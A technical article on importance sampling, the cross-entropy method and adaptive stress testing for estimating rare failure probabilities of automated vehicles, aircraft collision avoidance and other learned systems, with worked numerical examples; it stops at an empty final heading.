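# Importance sampling and the cross-entropy method for estimating rare failures of learned systems

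## Why rare failures cannot simply be counted, and what reweighting does

Importance sampling is a statistical method for estimating a probability or an average under one distribution from samples of another. Engineers use it when ordinary simulation would rarely produce the event of interest, such as a packet lost in a communications switch, a neutron that gets through a thick shield, or a crash by an automated vehicle. They simulate under altered conditions in which the event is common, then multiply each result by a factor that corrects for the alteration. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the altered conditions. The best-known way to automate this choice is the cross-entropy method, which fits the conditions to the worst cases from earlier rounds of simulation.

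Importance sampling and the cross-entropy method are older than modern machine learning. They matter for systems with trained components, such as automated vehicles, neural controllers and language models, because a large neural network is usually too complex to derive its failure rate from its design, so the rate has to be estimated by testing. The number of tests needed quickly becomes impractical as failures get rarer.

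### The quantity to estimate

Suppose a driving program follows other cars in simulated traffic. Each run of the simulator is one encounter, and a list of numbers, x, specifies everything that can vary in it: the initial gap, the speeds of both cars, and when and how hard the car ahead brakes. The *nominal distribution*, p(x), describes how probable each x is on the roads where the car will drive. Analysts build it from expert knowledge or learn it from data (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*). If the driving program itself makes random choices, x includes those too, so that x determines how the run goes.

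The *performance function* f(x) is a number computed from the run that measures how close it came to failure. Here it is the smallest time to collision during the encounter, where time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. A gap of 10 metres closing at 20 metres per second gives 0.5 seconds. The run is a failure if f(x) falls below a *threshold* γ, say 0.5 seconds. Other systems need other functions. For collision avoidance, Corso and colleagues give the miss distance as a common choice. For aircraft, they write out a formal rule that two planes must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The margin by which a flight satisfies such a rule can serve as f.

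Let I(x) equal 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is the average of I under the nominal distribution:

μ = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx

The failure probability μ depends on p and γ as much as on the car. If hard braking is twice as frequent in reality as under p, μ is wrong, and better sampling under the same p will not correct it. μ is also a probability per encounter, so a car with μ = 10⁻⁵ will fail about once in 100,000 kilometres if it meets one such encounter per kilometre, and about once in 10,000 if it meets ten.

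### What counting costs

The obvious procedure, *plain Monte Carlo*, draws N encounters from p, runs them all and reports the fraction that failed. Each run contributes a 1 with probability μ and a 0 otherwise, so a single contribution has variance μ(1 − μ), and the average of N independent runs has variance μ(1 − μ)/N. The square root of that is the standard error. What matters for a small probability is the *relative error*, the standard error divided by the probability itself:

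relative error = √(μ(1 − μ)/N) ÷ μ = √((1 − μ)/(Nμ))

An error of 0.001 would be excellent for a probability of one half but useless for one in 100,000, so the error is measured relative to the failure probability μ. Estimating μ = 10⁻⁵ with a relative error of 10% takes N = (1 − μ)/(0.01μ) = 9,999,900 runs, or about ten million.

For small μ, the relative error is close to 1/√(Nμ), where Nμ is the expected number of failures in N samples. A 10% relative error therefore requires about 100 failures, however rare they are, and observing that many takes about 100/μ samples.

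When the relative error is 10%, an estimate falls within 10% of the truth only about two times in three. Heidelberger, in *Fast Simulation of Rare Events in Queueing and Reliability Models*, uses a stricter standard, a 99% confidence interval that extends no more than 10% to either side of the estimate. Meeting it requires 2.576², or about 6.6, times as many runs.

| Failure probability | Runs for 10% relative error | Time for those runs at 10 seconds each, one processor | Runs for a 99% interval of ±10% |
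|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 100 thousand | 12 days | 660 thousand |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 million | 3.2 years | 66 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100 million | 32 years | 664 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 100 billion | 32,000 years | 664 billion |

One more digit of accuracy multiplies every entry by 100. Parallel machines help with the middle rows and do very little for the last.

Stopping after too few runs can leave an analyst without a useful estimate of the failure probability μ. If μ = 10⁻⁵, the expected number of failures in 100,000 runs is one, and the chance of seeing none is about 37%. The estimate is then exactly zero, and so is the standard error if the analyst computes it by putting that estimate into the formula. After about 300,000 runs without a failure, the analyst can state with 95% confidence that μ is below 10⁻⁵. But this is only an upper bound, so a developer cannot use two clean records to determine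 whether new software is twice as safe as the old.

Counting also discards information. An encounter that came within 0.6 seconds of collision and one that never came within 6 seconds both count as zero. The performance function gives them different values, and most methods for finding dangerous conditions rely on it.

### Changing the distribution and correcting for it

Suppose the tester draws encounters from some other distribution q(x), the *proposal distribution*, under which short gaps and hard braking are common. The raw fraction of failures is now meaningless as a failure rate. To recover μ, multiply and divide by q inside the integral:

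μ = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx = ∫ I(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

The right-hand side is an average under q, which is the distribution the tester is sampling from. It averages I(x) times the *importance weight* w(x) = p(x)/q(x). An encounter that q makes a thousand times more common than it is on the road gets a weight of one thousandth. The estimator follows directly. Draw x₁, …, x_N from q, run the simulator on each, and compute

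μ̂ = (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ)

Dividing by q(x) requires q(x) to be positive wherever p(x) is positive and the run fails, so the proposal must cover every failure that the nominal distribution allows. It need not cover safe encounters, because I(x) is zero for them and they add nothing to the integral.

The tester must be able to calculate p(x) and q(x) for each sampled x, not just draw samples from p and q. When an encounter consists of many independent draws, such as a new acceleration for the car ahead at every time step, Heidelberger gives the weight as the product of the ratios for each draw. If each state depends on the one before, the ratios use transition probabilities instead. The tester can treat the simulator and the driving program as black boxes because only the inputs change, and the runs are independent, so they can easily be split across many machines. A weighted run usually takes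 somewhat more computation than an ordinary one, but the reduction in the number of runs generally far outweighs this.

The estimator is unbiased, and the proof takes two lines. Every term of the sum has the same expectation, so

E[μ̂] = E[I(x) w(x)] under q = ∫ I(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

= ∫ I(x) p(x) dx = μ

Canceling q in the second line is valid only if q is positive on all the failures, which is why the covering condition is needed.

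### A calculation by hand

Imagine a world with only four kinds of encounter, each of which always turns out the same way. The threshold is 0.5 seconds.

| Encounter | Smallest time to collision | Nominal p | Proposal q | Weight p/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady following | 6.0 s | 0.98999 | 0.10 | 9.9 |
| Moderate braking | 2.1 s | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.033 |
| Hard braking at a short gap | 0.4 s (failure) | 0.000008 | 0.40 | 0.00002 |
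| Another car cuts in and brakes | 0.3 s (failure) | 0.000002 | 0.20 | 0.00001 |

The true failure probability is 0.000008 + 0.000002 = 10⁻⁵. A hundred plain Monte Carlo runs would include no failures 99.9% of the time.

Now draw a hundred encounters from q instead. Say they come out as 11 of steady following, 28 of moderate braking, 43 of hard braking and 18 cut-ins. The car fails 61 times. The 39 safe runs contribute nothing, whatever their weights, and the estimate is

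(43 × 0.00002 + 18 × 0.00001) / 100 = 0.0000104

which is 4% too high. That is fairly typical luck. One term of the sum has variance 0.4 × 0.00002² + 0.2 × 0.00001² − 0.00001² = 0.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the relative error after a hundred runs is about 9%, and 80 runs would bring it to 10%. Counting needed ten million. (A still better q exists, the zero-variance proposal, from which a single run would give the exact answer, but writing it down requires knowing μ already.)

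In this example, the tester already knew which encounters fail and how probable they are, and could have just added the two probabilities. Suppose instead that the tester never thought of the cut-in and gave its share of the proposal to hard braking, which then has q = 0.6 and a weight of 0.0000133. The estimates then average 0.000008, which is 20% too low, and more runs only bring the estimate closer to that wrong value. The computed relative error, the tester's only measure of precision, drops from about 9% to about 8%, so the estimate looks more precise even though it leaves out the cut-in.

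### What "unbiased" leaves open

An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many repetitions of the whole experiment, but a tester usually performs only one. If the proposal gives the cut-in a probability of 0.0001 instead of zero, taken from hard braking, the covering condition holds again. But with a hundred runs per experiment, 99 experiments in 100 will contain no cut-in and will give an estimate near 0.000008 at best. Nearly all of the rest will contain a single cut-in, whose weight of 0.02 raises the estimate to about twenty times the true value. Hardly any single experiment gives the correct value, even though the average over all of them is exactly right.

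Heidelberger stresses that importance sampling does not always reduce the variance, and gives the example of estimating the probability that an exponentially distributed quantity exceeds some limit. If the proposal is another exponential distribution with at least twice the rate (so at most half the mean), the variance of the estimate is infinite.

Suppose the nominal mean is 1 and the limit is 11.5, so that μ is about 10⁻⁵. A proposal with mean 11.5 puts many draws past the limit and reaches a 10% relative error after about 1,500 draws. A proposal with mean 0.5 also satisfies the covering condition and is also unbiased, but it produces a value above 11.5 only about once in ten billion draws. Out of ten thousand experiments with a million draws each, all but about one will give an estimate of exactly zero. The remaining estimate will be roughly 0.05 or more, which is at least several thousand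 times too large.

Nobody would choose that proposal for a one-dimensional problem, where the direction of failure is obvious. In an encounter with hundreds of inputs and a neural network driving, it is much easier to push some inputs the wrong way without noticing. The estimate then usually comes out too low, because the heavily weighted samples that should have raised it rarely turn up.

### Where the method came from

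The original problem was reactor shielding. Almost no neutrons cross a thick shield, so nearly all the computation in a faithful simulation goes to particles that the shield absorbs. Kahn (1948), in *Particle histories for plane slabs*, a preliminary report for the RAND Corporation, was already looking for a compromise between many simple particle histories and fewer, more elaborate ones. The literature gives conflicting dates for what followed because Kahn and Harris presented their much-cited paper at a symposium in mid-1949, but the proceedings came out only in 1951. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, finds the identity above in a report that Kahn wrote in June 1949, under the name "quota sampling". The physicist Gerald Goertzel suggested the name "importance sampling", which first appeared in print in 1950. Survey statisticians had already known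 versions of the idea for years. Kahn and Marshall (1953), in *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations*, presented importance sampling as a general tool.

Statisticians used importance sampling to study sequential tests, in which an analyst adds up observations one at a time and stops when the sum leaves a fixed interval. Siegmund (1976), in *Importance Sampling in the Monte Carlo Study of Sequential Tests*, estimated the small probability that the sum leaves the interval at the unlikely end. He used exponential tilting, which multiplies the nominal density by an exponential factor that pushes samples toward the rare event, and proved which tilt is best as that end moves farther away.

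Queues and communication networks came next. By 1995, when Heidelberger published the journal version of his survey, researchers had estimated a waiting-time probability of about 10⁻⁹ to within 5% from 129 simulations of a simple queue at half its capacity. Structural engineers, who want the probability that a load exceeds a structure's strength, developed their own versions in parallel. Rubinstein (1997), in *Optimization of computer simulation models with rare events*, had the computer adapt the proposal, and the cross-entropy method grew out of that work.

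Researchers first applied the method to automated decision-making in aircraft collision avoidance. Applications to automated vehicles followed from about 2016, and to language models from 2024. For language models, x is a prompt or a generated text instead of a traffic encounter.

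## Deciding between searching for failures and estimating their probability

A developer testing the driving program can ask whether any encounter makes it crash, which crash is the most likely, or how often it crashes. Corso and colleagues treat these as separate tasks:

- *Falsification* finds any x with f(x) < γ.
- *Most-likely failure analysis* finds the x with the largest p(x) among those with f(x) < γ.
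- *Failure probability estimation* computes μ.

Finding one crash is enough to start a repair or to reject a program that must never crash. Few road vehicles could meet that standard, because some crashes are unavoidable. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane too late for anyone to react. Knowing the most likely crash helps the developer choose what to repair first. Deciding whether to release the program under a limit such as "at most one crash in 100,000 encounters" requires an estimate of μ, because the limit is a probability.

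### Falsification

Falsification minimizes the performance function f. The search starts from an encounter, such as one with a minimum time to collision of 6 seconds, and repeatedly modifies it, keeping the changes that lower f, until f falls below the threshold γ.

A search that only accepts decreases in f can get stuck at an encounter that has a lower f than its neighbours but is still safe. Simulated annealing, one of many optimizers in use, therefore sometimes accepts an increase. It accepts an increase of Δ with probability exp(−βΔ), so with β = 2 per second, it accepts a half-second increase 37% of the time.

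The choice of f matters. For the aircraft rule of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, f is usually the larger of the two excess distances. If two aircraft are 5,000 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet apart vertically, the excesses are 4,500 and 200 feet, so f is 4,500 and small changes of altitude don't change it. Rescaling the two distances helps with this.

This search does not use the nominal distribution, so it can return a crash that would never happen on a real road. If it finds no crash, the developer cannot tell whether none exists or the optimizer missed it.

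### Adaptive stress testing, step by step

Adaptive stress testing brings p into the search in order to find the most likely failure. Lee and colleagues set it up as a sequential decision problem:

1. The simulator advances in time steps. At each step it is in a state s_t, and normally draws random disturbances x_t, such as the braking of the car ahead or an error in a sensor reading, from p(x_t | s_t).
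2. A search algorithm, the *solver*, chooses the disturbances instead. They contain all the randomness, so the same sequence always reproduces the same run.
3. At each step the solver receives a reward of log p(x_t | s_t). At the end it receives a constant bonus if the run failed, or a penalty equal to the miss distance if it did not.
4. The solver repeats the run many times and adjusts its choices to raise the total reward.

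The log-probabilities of the individual disturbances sum to the log-likelihood of the whole sequence, so a failing run's total reward is that log-likelihood plus the bonus. If the bonus is large enough, every failing run has a higher total reward than every safe one, and the run with the highest reward is the most likely failure.

Suppose one crash requires three hard-braking steps with probability 0.01 each and seven ordinary steps with probability 0.5 each, so its log-likelihood is −18.7. Another requires one emergency stop with probability 0.0001 and nine ordinary steps, so its log-likelihood is −15.4. The solver ranks the second crash higher because it is about 25 times as likely.

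Lee and colleagues used *Monte Carlo tree search* as the solver. The solver only needs to set the seed of the simulator's random number generator, so it works on software whose internal state is hidden. Each branch of the tree is a sequence of seeds. In each iteration, the solver follows branches with a high average reward, adding a bonus for those it has rarely tried. It then adds a new seed, finishes the run with random seeds, and updates the averages along the branch.

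Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced tree search with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. In all three of their pedestrian-crossing scenarios, the network found a more likely collision than tree search did.

### Results on aircraft and on a truck

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They drew 100 two-aircraft starting situations from a statistical model of US air traffic and ran 2,000 search iterations on each. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. In 18 of the 100 situations, it found a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, plain Monte Carlo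 found none. The result is inconclusive for the other 82 situations.

Searches with three aircraft found 25 near mid-air collisions in 100 situations. In some of them, conflicting messages between the aircraft led the system to give all three the same climb rate, so they closed in on each other without separating vertically. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

The 18% is the share of searches that succeeded, and is weak evidence of how often ACAS X fails. Lee and colleagues also reproduce results from large simulation studies of a later version. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.036% over 75 million simulated encounters and 1.9% over a different set of 100,000, about fifty times higher for the same software.

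*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the planning software of a commercial automated truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the disturbances are errors in that vehicle's perceived position. The paper compares adaptive stress testing with diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly trains a generative model on the 30% of runs that came closest to a collision.

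| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs ending in collision | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | not given |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Adaptive stress testing produced about thirty times as many collisions, but those collisions were much less likely, and Warner and colleagues warn that the method tends to repeat a single pattern. Neither percentage is a collision rate for the truck. The 2,000 plain runs had no collisions, which puts the rate below about 0.15% per cut-in with 95% confidence. This limit holds only for the assumed errors, which the team chose as an upper bound on what the perception system may produce instead of measuring real sensors.

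### Why neither the count nor the worst case gives the rate

Imagine three versions of the driving program. Each fails in a certain number of distinct kinds of encounter, all equally probable for that version.

| Version | Kinds of encounter that fail | Probability of each | Failure probability μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| B | 5,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| C | 20,000 | 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

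In a fleet that has a million encounters a day, B crashes fifty times a day, A once a day, and C once every five days, so B is the worst version. A developer who counts distinct failures would instead pick C as the worst, and one who compares the most likely failures would pick A, whose single failure is 100 times as probable as any of B's. The failure probability depends on both how many failing encounters there are and how probable each one is, so a search that reports only one of these is not enough to determine it. The count from a real search is even less informative, because it also depends on how long the search ran and whether it kept returning near-copies of the same crash.

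With continuous inputs, the likelihood of a single failure is a probability density, which depends on the units. Switching fifty distance inputs from feet to metres multiplies the density of the same run by about 6 × 10²⁵. Lee and colleagues report a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one of their near mid-air collisions. This figure helps to rank the collision against similar runs from the same model, but it is not the event's probability.

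### The cases for search and for estimation

Searching for failures is cheap. After training, adaptive stress testing cost Warner and colleagues about two cents of cloud computing per collision found. The search also produces a run that an engineer can replay. In one pedestrian scenario, Koren and colleagues found that their driving program ignored people who had not yet stepped off the curb, and the repair was to extend the program's sensing range.

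Searching for failures also doesn't require a trusted nominal distribution p. A crash found by falsification is real whatever p is. In adaptive stress testing, a mistaken p affects which crash ranks as most likely, but that crash is still real. This makes search useful early in development, when the software changes too often for a careful probability estimate to stay valid.

Not every failure is useful for repair, though. In the other two pedestrian scenarios, the pedestrian walked into the car's path and was to blame, so the collisions suggested no change to the program. Koren and colleagues propose counting only collisions for which the vehicle is responsible. A more serious limit is that falsification usually explores only part of the failure space (*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, 2026). A developer who has repaired every failure a search found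 therefore still doesn't know what failures remain.

Estimation answers the release question and also ranks the failures by their share of the failure probability, which a list of crashes doesn't show. In the four-encounter example with μ = 10⁻⁵, hard braking at a short gap accounted for 80% of the failure probability and the cut-in for 20%. Repairing the hard-braking failure would therefore reduce μ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, while repairing the cut-in would reduce it only to 8 × 10⁻⁶.

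Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, go further and argue that estimation accomplishes all three tasks. Estimating μ generates a distribution of failures, so it also falsifies the system, and the most likely failure is the one in that distribution with the highest p.

Estimating the probability of failure makes sense if the samples reach every important region of failure and the developer has enough computing time to generate them, but neither condition is guaranteed. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) says that existing importance sampling methods do not scale to long sequences of decisions with many possible states, and proposes a method for such cases. Estimation also requires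 a nominal distribution that the decision-makers accept, which for many systems is harder to get than computing time.

Engineers at Waymo have combined searching for failures and estimating their probability in one procedure (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024, *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*).

### From found failures to a proposal

Failures found by a search can also be the starting point for an estimate. Corso and colleagues note that, in principle, any of the search methods can supply them. The analyst groups similar failures, places a bell-shaped density over each group, and uses the mixture as the proposal q. The analyst must then draw fresh samples from q rather than reuse the search's runs, because the weight p(x)/q(x) requires the density each run was sampled from, and that density is usually unknown for an adaptive search.

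If the search found only some of the failures, the estimate will be too low, as it was when the tester overlooked the cut-in. Suppose a search of version B found 1,000 of the 5,000 failing kinds of encounter, and the analyst samples evenly from those 1,000. Every run fails and has the same weight, 10⁻⁸/0.001 = 10⁻⁵, so the estimate is exactly 10⁻⁵ with a computed standard error of zero. The true value is 5 × 10⁻⁵, so version B would wrongly pass a release limit of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

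### A short decision guide

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| The software is still changing, or nobody trusts p | Falsification, followed by repairs |
| p is good enough to rank failures but not to state a rate | Adaptive stress testing, restarted several times to find different failures |
| A release limit, a trusted p, and enough computing time for about 100/μ runs | Plain Monte Carlo |
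| A release limit and a trusted p, but too little computing time for that | Importance sampling, or multilevel splitting, which estimates μ through a series of stricter and stricter thresholds |
| A release limit but no trusted p | Better data on the operating conditions before any estimate |

Plain Monte Carlo is also enough when the developer only has to show that μ is below a limit and expects it to be far below. For road tests, *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) recommends driving about three times the target average distance between crashes without having one. New York's taxis had one critical crash per 134 million miles in 2015, so showing that a vehicle matches them would take about 400 million miles without a critical crash.

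Simulation is often fast enough to use the same rule. Showing with 95% confidence that μ is below 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, or three and a half days on one processor at ten seconds per run. If μ is 10⁻⁶, there is a 97% chance that none of the 30,000 runs will fail. If μ is 5 × 10⁻⁵, which also meets the limit, that chance is only 22%, so the developer will probably need to estimate μ itself.

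## What makes a proposal distribution good

Importance sampling is unbiased for every proposal that covers the failures, so a good proposal is one whose estimates vary less. In the four-encounter example, 80 runs gave a 10% relative error, while the exponential proposal with mean 0.5 had infinite variance. The variance formula explains this difference and identifies the best possible proposal.

### From the second moment to the number of runs

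Each run contributes I(x)w(x) to the sum. The mean of this contribution is μ, so its variance is M − μ², where M is the *second moment*, the average under q of the squared contribution:

M = ∫ I(x) [p(x)/q(x)]² q(x) dx = ∫ I(x) p(x)²/q(x) dx

The average of N independent runs has variance (M − μ²)/N. Dividing by μ² and taking the square root gives

relative error = √((M/μ² − 1)/N)

so a 10% relative error takes N = 100 × (M/μ² − 1) runs. The ratio M/μ² is never below 1, because a variance cannot be negative. In plain Monte Carlo q equals p, so M equals μ, the ratio is 1/μ, and the formula gives the familiar 100/μ runs or so.

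The integrand p²/q is large wherever the proposal makes a failure too rare compared with its nominal probability. Three proposals for the four-encounter example, where hard braking fails with probability 8 × 10⁻⁶ and the cut-in with 2 × 10⁻⁶, have very different costs:

| Probability of hard braking under q | Probability of the cut-in under q | Runs that fail | M/μ² | Runs for 10% relative error |
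|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% | 1.8 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 100% | 3.25 | 225 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The proposal in the second row produces a failure on every run but still needs almost three times as many runs as the proposal in the first row, because it samples the two failures in the wrong proportions.

### The zero-variance proposal

In the last row, both failures have a weight of 10⁻⁵, so every run contributes exactly μ. The same construction works for any system. The variance is zero only if I(x)p(x)/q(x) has a single value c for every x that q can produce. Then q(x) = I(x)p(x)/c, and because a density must integrate to 1, c = ∫ I(x)p(x) dx = μ. The *zero-variance proposal* is therefore

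q*(x) = I(x) p(x)/μ

This is the nominal distribution restricted to the failures and rescaled, or equivalently the distribution of encounters given that the car failed.

An analyst cannot use q* directly, because its normalizing constant is the unknown probability μ. Drawing samples from q* is the smaller problem, because the failures from a long plain Monte Carlo run are exact draws from it, and other methods produce approximate draws with less computation. But the weight of each draw is p(x)/q*(x) = μ, so calculating the weight requires already knowing μ.

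The formula is still a useful guide. Inside the failure region, the proposal should be proportional to the nominal density, so that the most likely failures are sampled most often, rather than the most severe ones. A collision at very high speed may be far less likely than one that only just crosses the threshold, and in that case a proposal concentrated on high-speed collisions gives a poor estimate of μ.

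*Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, by L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, gives the zero-variance proposal for a system that evolves in steps. The proposal multiplies the nominal probability of moving from state s to state t by h(t)/h(s), where h(s) is the probability of eventually failing from s. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard with probability 0.004, and that this raises the probability of a collision from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. The factor is 100, so hard braking should have probability 0.4 at that step. Like μ, h is unknown, but an approximation to it gives a usable proposal because the tester can calculate the weights for whatever transition probabilities the simulation used.

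However, a proposal q that is close to q* in most places can still give a poor estimator, because a few regions where q is much too small can dominate M. L'Ecuyer and colleagues construct examples in which a reasonably good approximation of the zero-variance proposal gives a poor estimator.

### Exponential tilting, and a normal variable above 4

*Exponential tilting*, which Siegmund used for sequential tests, is the standard way to move a distribution toward failure while keeping the weights easy to calculate. With the rescaling written out, the tilted density is

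q_θ(x) = p(x) exp(θx − λ(θ)), where λ(θ) = log ∫ exp(θx) p(x) dx

The weight is then exp(λ(θ) − θx). With several inputs, θ is a vector and θx is a dot product. Tilting an exponential distribution gives another exponential with a different mean, such as the proposal with mean 11.5 that worked well earlier. Tilting a normal distribution moves its mean without changing its spread. For a standard normal, λ(θ) = θ²/2 and the tilted density is a normal centred at θ.

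Take a single standard normal input Z, and let the system fail when Z exceeds 4, so that μ = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. (Large values are the dangerous ones here, so a higher threshold means a rarer failure.) With the proposal centred at θ,

M = ∫ from 4 to ∞ of p(x) exp(θ²/2 − θx) dx = exp(θ²) P(Z > 4 + θ)

where the last step completes the square in the exponent. With θ = 4, M is exp(16) × P(Z > 8) = 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is about 5.5 times μ². The estimate therefore needs about 450 samples for a 10% relative error, against 3.2 million for plain Monte Carlo.

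| Centre of the proposal | Samples above 4 | M/μ² | Samples for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain Monte Carlo) | 0.003% | 32,000 | 3.2 million |
| 2 | 2.3% | 54 | 5,300 |
| 3 | 16% | 10.3 | 930 |
| 4 | 50% | 5.5 | 450 |
| 5 | 84% | 8.1 | 710 |
| 6 | 98% | 33 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 99.997% | 11,000 | 1.1 million |
| 9 | 99.99997% | 920,000 | 92 million |

The best centre is about 4.12, which needs four fewer samples than a centre of 4. For centres beyond 4.12, the number of samples needed rises sharply, even though nearly every sample is a failure. A proposal centred at 9 needs almost thirty times as many samples as plain Monte Carlo.

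The reason is that 89% of the failure probability lies between 4 and 4.5. A proposal centred at 8 produces a sample below 4.5 only about once in 4,300 draws, so an experiment with 450 draws has a 90% chance of containing none. Experiments without one give an average estimate of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, about a ninth of the true value. When a draw does land near 4.2, its weight is about 0.2, thousands of times larger than μ. If all 450 runs fail, a tester might well mistake the high failure rate for evidence of an excellent proposal.

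Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, relate the required sample size to the mismatch between q and q*. For sums of many independent terms, the sample size grows like exp(D), where D is the *relative entropy*, the average of log(q*(x)/q(x)) over draws from q*. For the proposal centred at 8, exp(D) is about 5,000. It takes roughly that many draws to reach the region that matters, and many more to get a precise estimate.

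A normal proposal centred at 4 still wastes the half of its samples that fall below the threshold. The lecture notes *Importance sampling II* suggest an exponential distribution that starts at the threshold. Just above 4, the normal density falls off roughly like exp(−4(x − 4)), so a rate of 4 is the natural choice. This proposal follows q* so closely that M/μ² is 1.01, and a single draw has a relative error of about 10%.

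But the shifted exponential relies on knowing exactly where failure begins. If the analyst starts it at 4.1, it misses 35% of the failure probability, and the computed relative error does not reflect the omission. The normal proposal has no such cutoff. For a driving program whose failure boundary nobody can write down, covering the area around the suspected failure region is usually worth the extra few hundred runs.

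### How the cost grows as failures get rarer

Theorists compare proposals by letting the failure become rarer and rarer and watching M/μ². They use two standards:

- An estimator has *bounded relative error* if M/μ² stays below some fixed number as μ goes to zero. The number of runs for a given precision then stays bounded too, however rare the failure.
- An estimator has *logarithmic efficiency* if log M/log μ tends to 2. The ratio M/μ² may then grow, but more slowly than any positive power of 1/μ.

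The limit of 2 is the best possible, because M is at least μ². Plain Monte Carlo has M = μ, so its value is always 1. Bounded relative error implies logarithmic efficiency, but an estimator can have the second property without the first, as the normal example shows when the threshold γ rises and the proposal stays centred on it:

| Threshold γ | μ | M/μ² | log M/log μ | Samples for 10% relative error | Plain Monte Carlo |
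|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 × 10⁻² | 3.3 | 1.68 | 230 | 4,300 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.5 | 1.84 | 450 | 3.2 million |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.9 | 1.90 | 690 | 100 billion |
| 8 | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10.3 | 1.93 | 930 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |

The ratio is exp(γ²) P(Z > 2γ)/P(Z > γ)². Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) show in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that it grows in proportion to γ. For large γ it is close to 1.25γ. The relative error is therefore unbounded, but the ratio grows so much more slowly than 1/μ that the estimator is still logarithmically efficient. The exponential proposal that starts at γ with rate γ has bounded relative error, and its ratio approaches 1 as γ grows.

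In practice the weaker property is often good enough. L'Ecuyer and colleagues point out that many of the best available estimators in queueing and finance have only logarithmic efficiency. They also stress that neither property accounts for computing time or guarantees a reliable estimate of the variance, which is often harder to estimate than μ.

### Large deviations and the most likely path to failure

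Most proofs of logarithmic efficiency use *large deviations theory*, the branch of probability that studies how fast the probabilities of unusual events shrink. Its main practical lesson is that when a very unlikely event happens, it usually happens in the most likely of the ways it could.

Suppose a sensor makes an independent standard normal error at each of 16 time steps, and the car crashes if the errors add up to more than 16. The sum has a standard deviation of 4, so the crash probability is again 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. The density of a whole sequence of errors is proportional to exp(−½ Σ xᵢ²). Among sequences that reach 16, this factor is largest when every error equals 1, which gives exp(−8). One error of 16 and fifteen zeros gives exp(−128). The typical crash therefore comes from many moderate errors in the same direction.

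The 8 in the exponent is the value of the *rate function* at the most likely failure. For general inputs, the rate function at a point y is the largest value of θy − λ(θ) over all θ. The failure probability is exp(−8) times a factor that changes much more slowly than the exponential. Ignoring that factor gives an estimate of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high, so the theory is more useful for choosing a proposal than for estimating the probability without simulation.

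The proposal it recommends is to tilt until the most likely failure becomes the average outcome. In the sensor example, this means giving every error a mean of 1. If S is the sum of the errors, the weight is exp(8 − S), which is at most exp(−8) for every crash because S is at least 16. M is therefore at most exp(−16), and since μ² shrinks at the same exponential rate, the estimator is logarithmically efficient. The calculation is the same as for one normal variable above 4, so 450 runs are enough despite the 16 inputs. (With many inputs, even small mistakes in the tilt add up.)

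Tilting too little causes a different failure, in which no run crashes and the estimate is zero. For example, a run of 100 time steps that crashes when its errors sum to more than 100 has a crash probability of 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴. If the analyst gives each error a mean of 0.5, that probability rises only to 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and an experiment with 10,000 runs gives an estimate of exactly zero 99.7% of the time. Choi and Glynn prove more generally that the probability that an under-tilted estimate is zero approaches one unless the sample size grows exponentially and fast enough.

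The proof relies on the bound on the weights, which requires every other failure to lie beyond the plane that passes through the most likely failure at right angles to the tilt θ. This condition holds when the failure region is convex. A failure on the near side of the plane can have a very large weight. The standard remedy for such failures is a mixture of several tilts, each aimed at a *dominating point*, the most likely failure in its own part of the region.

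### What researchers have proved for neural networks

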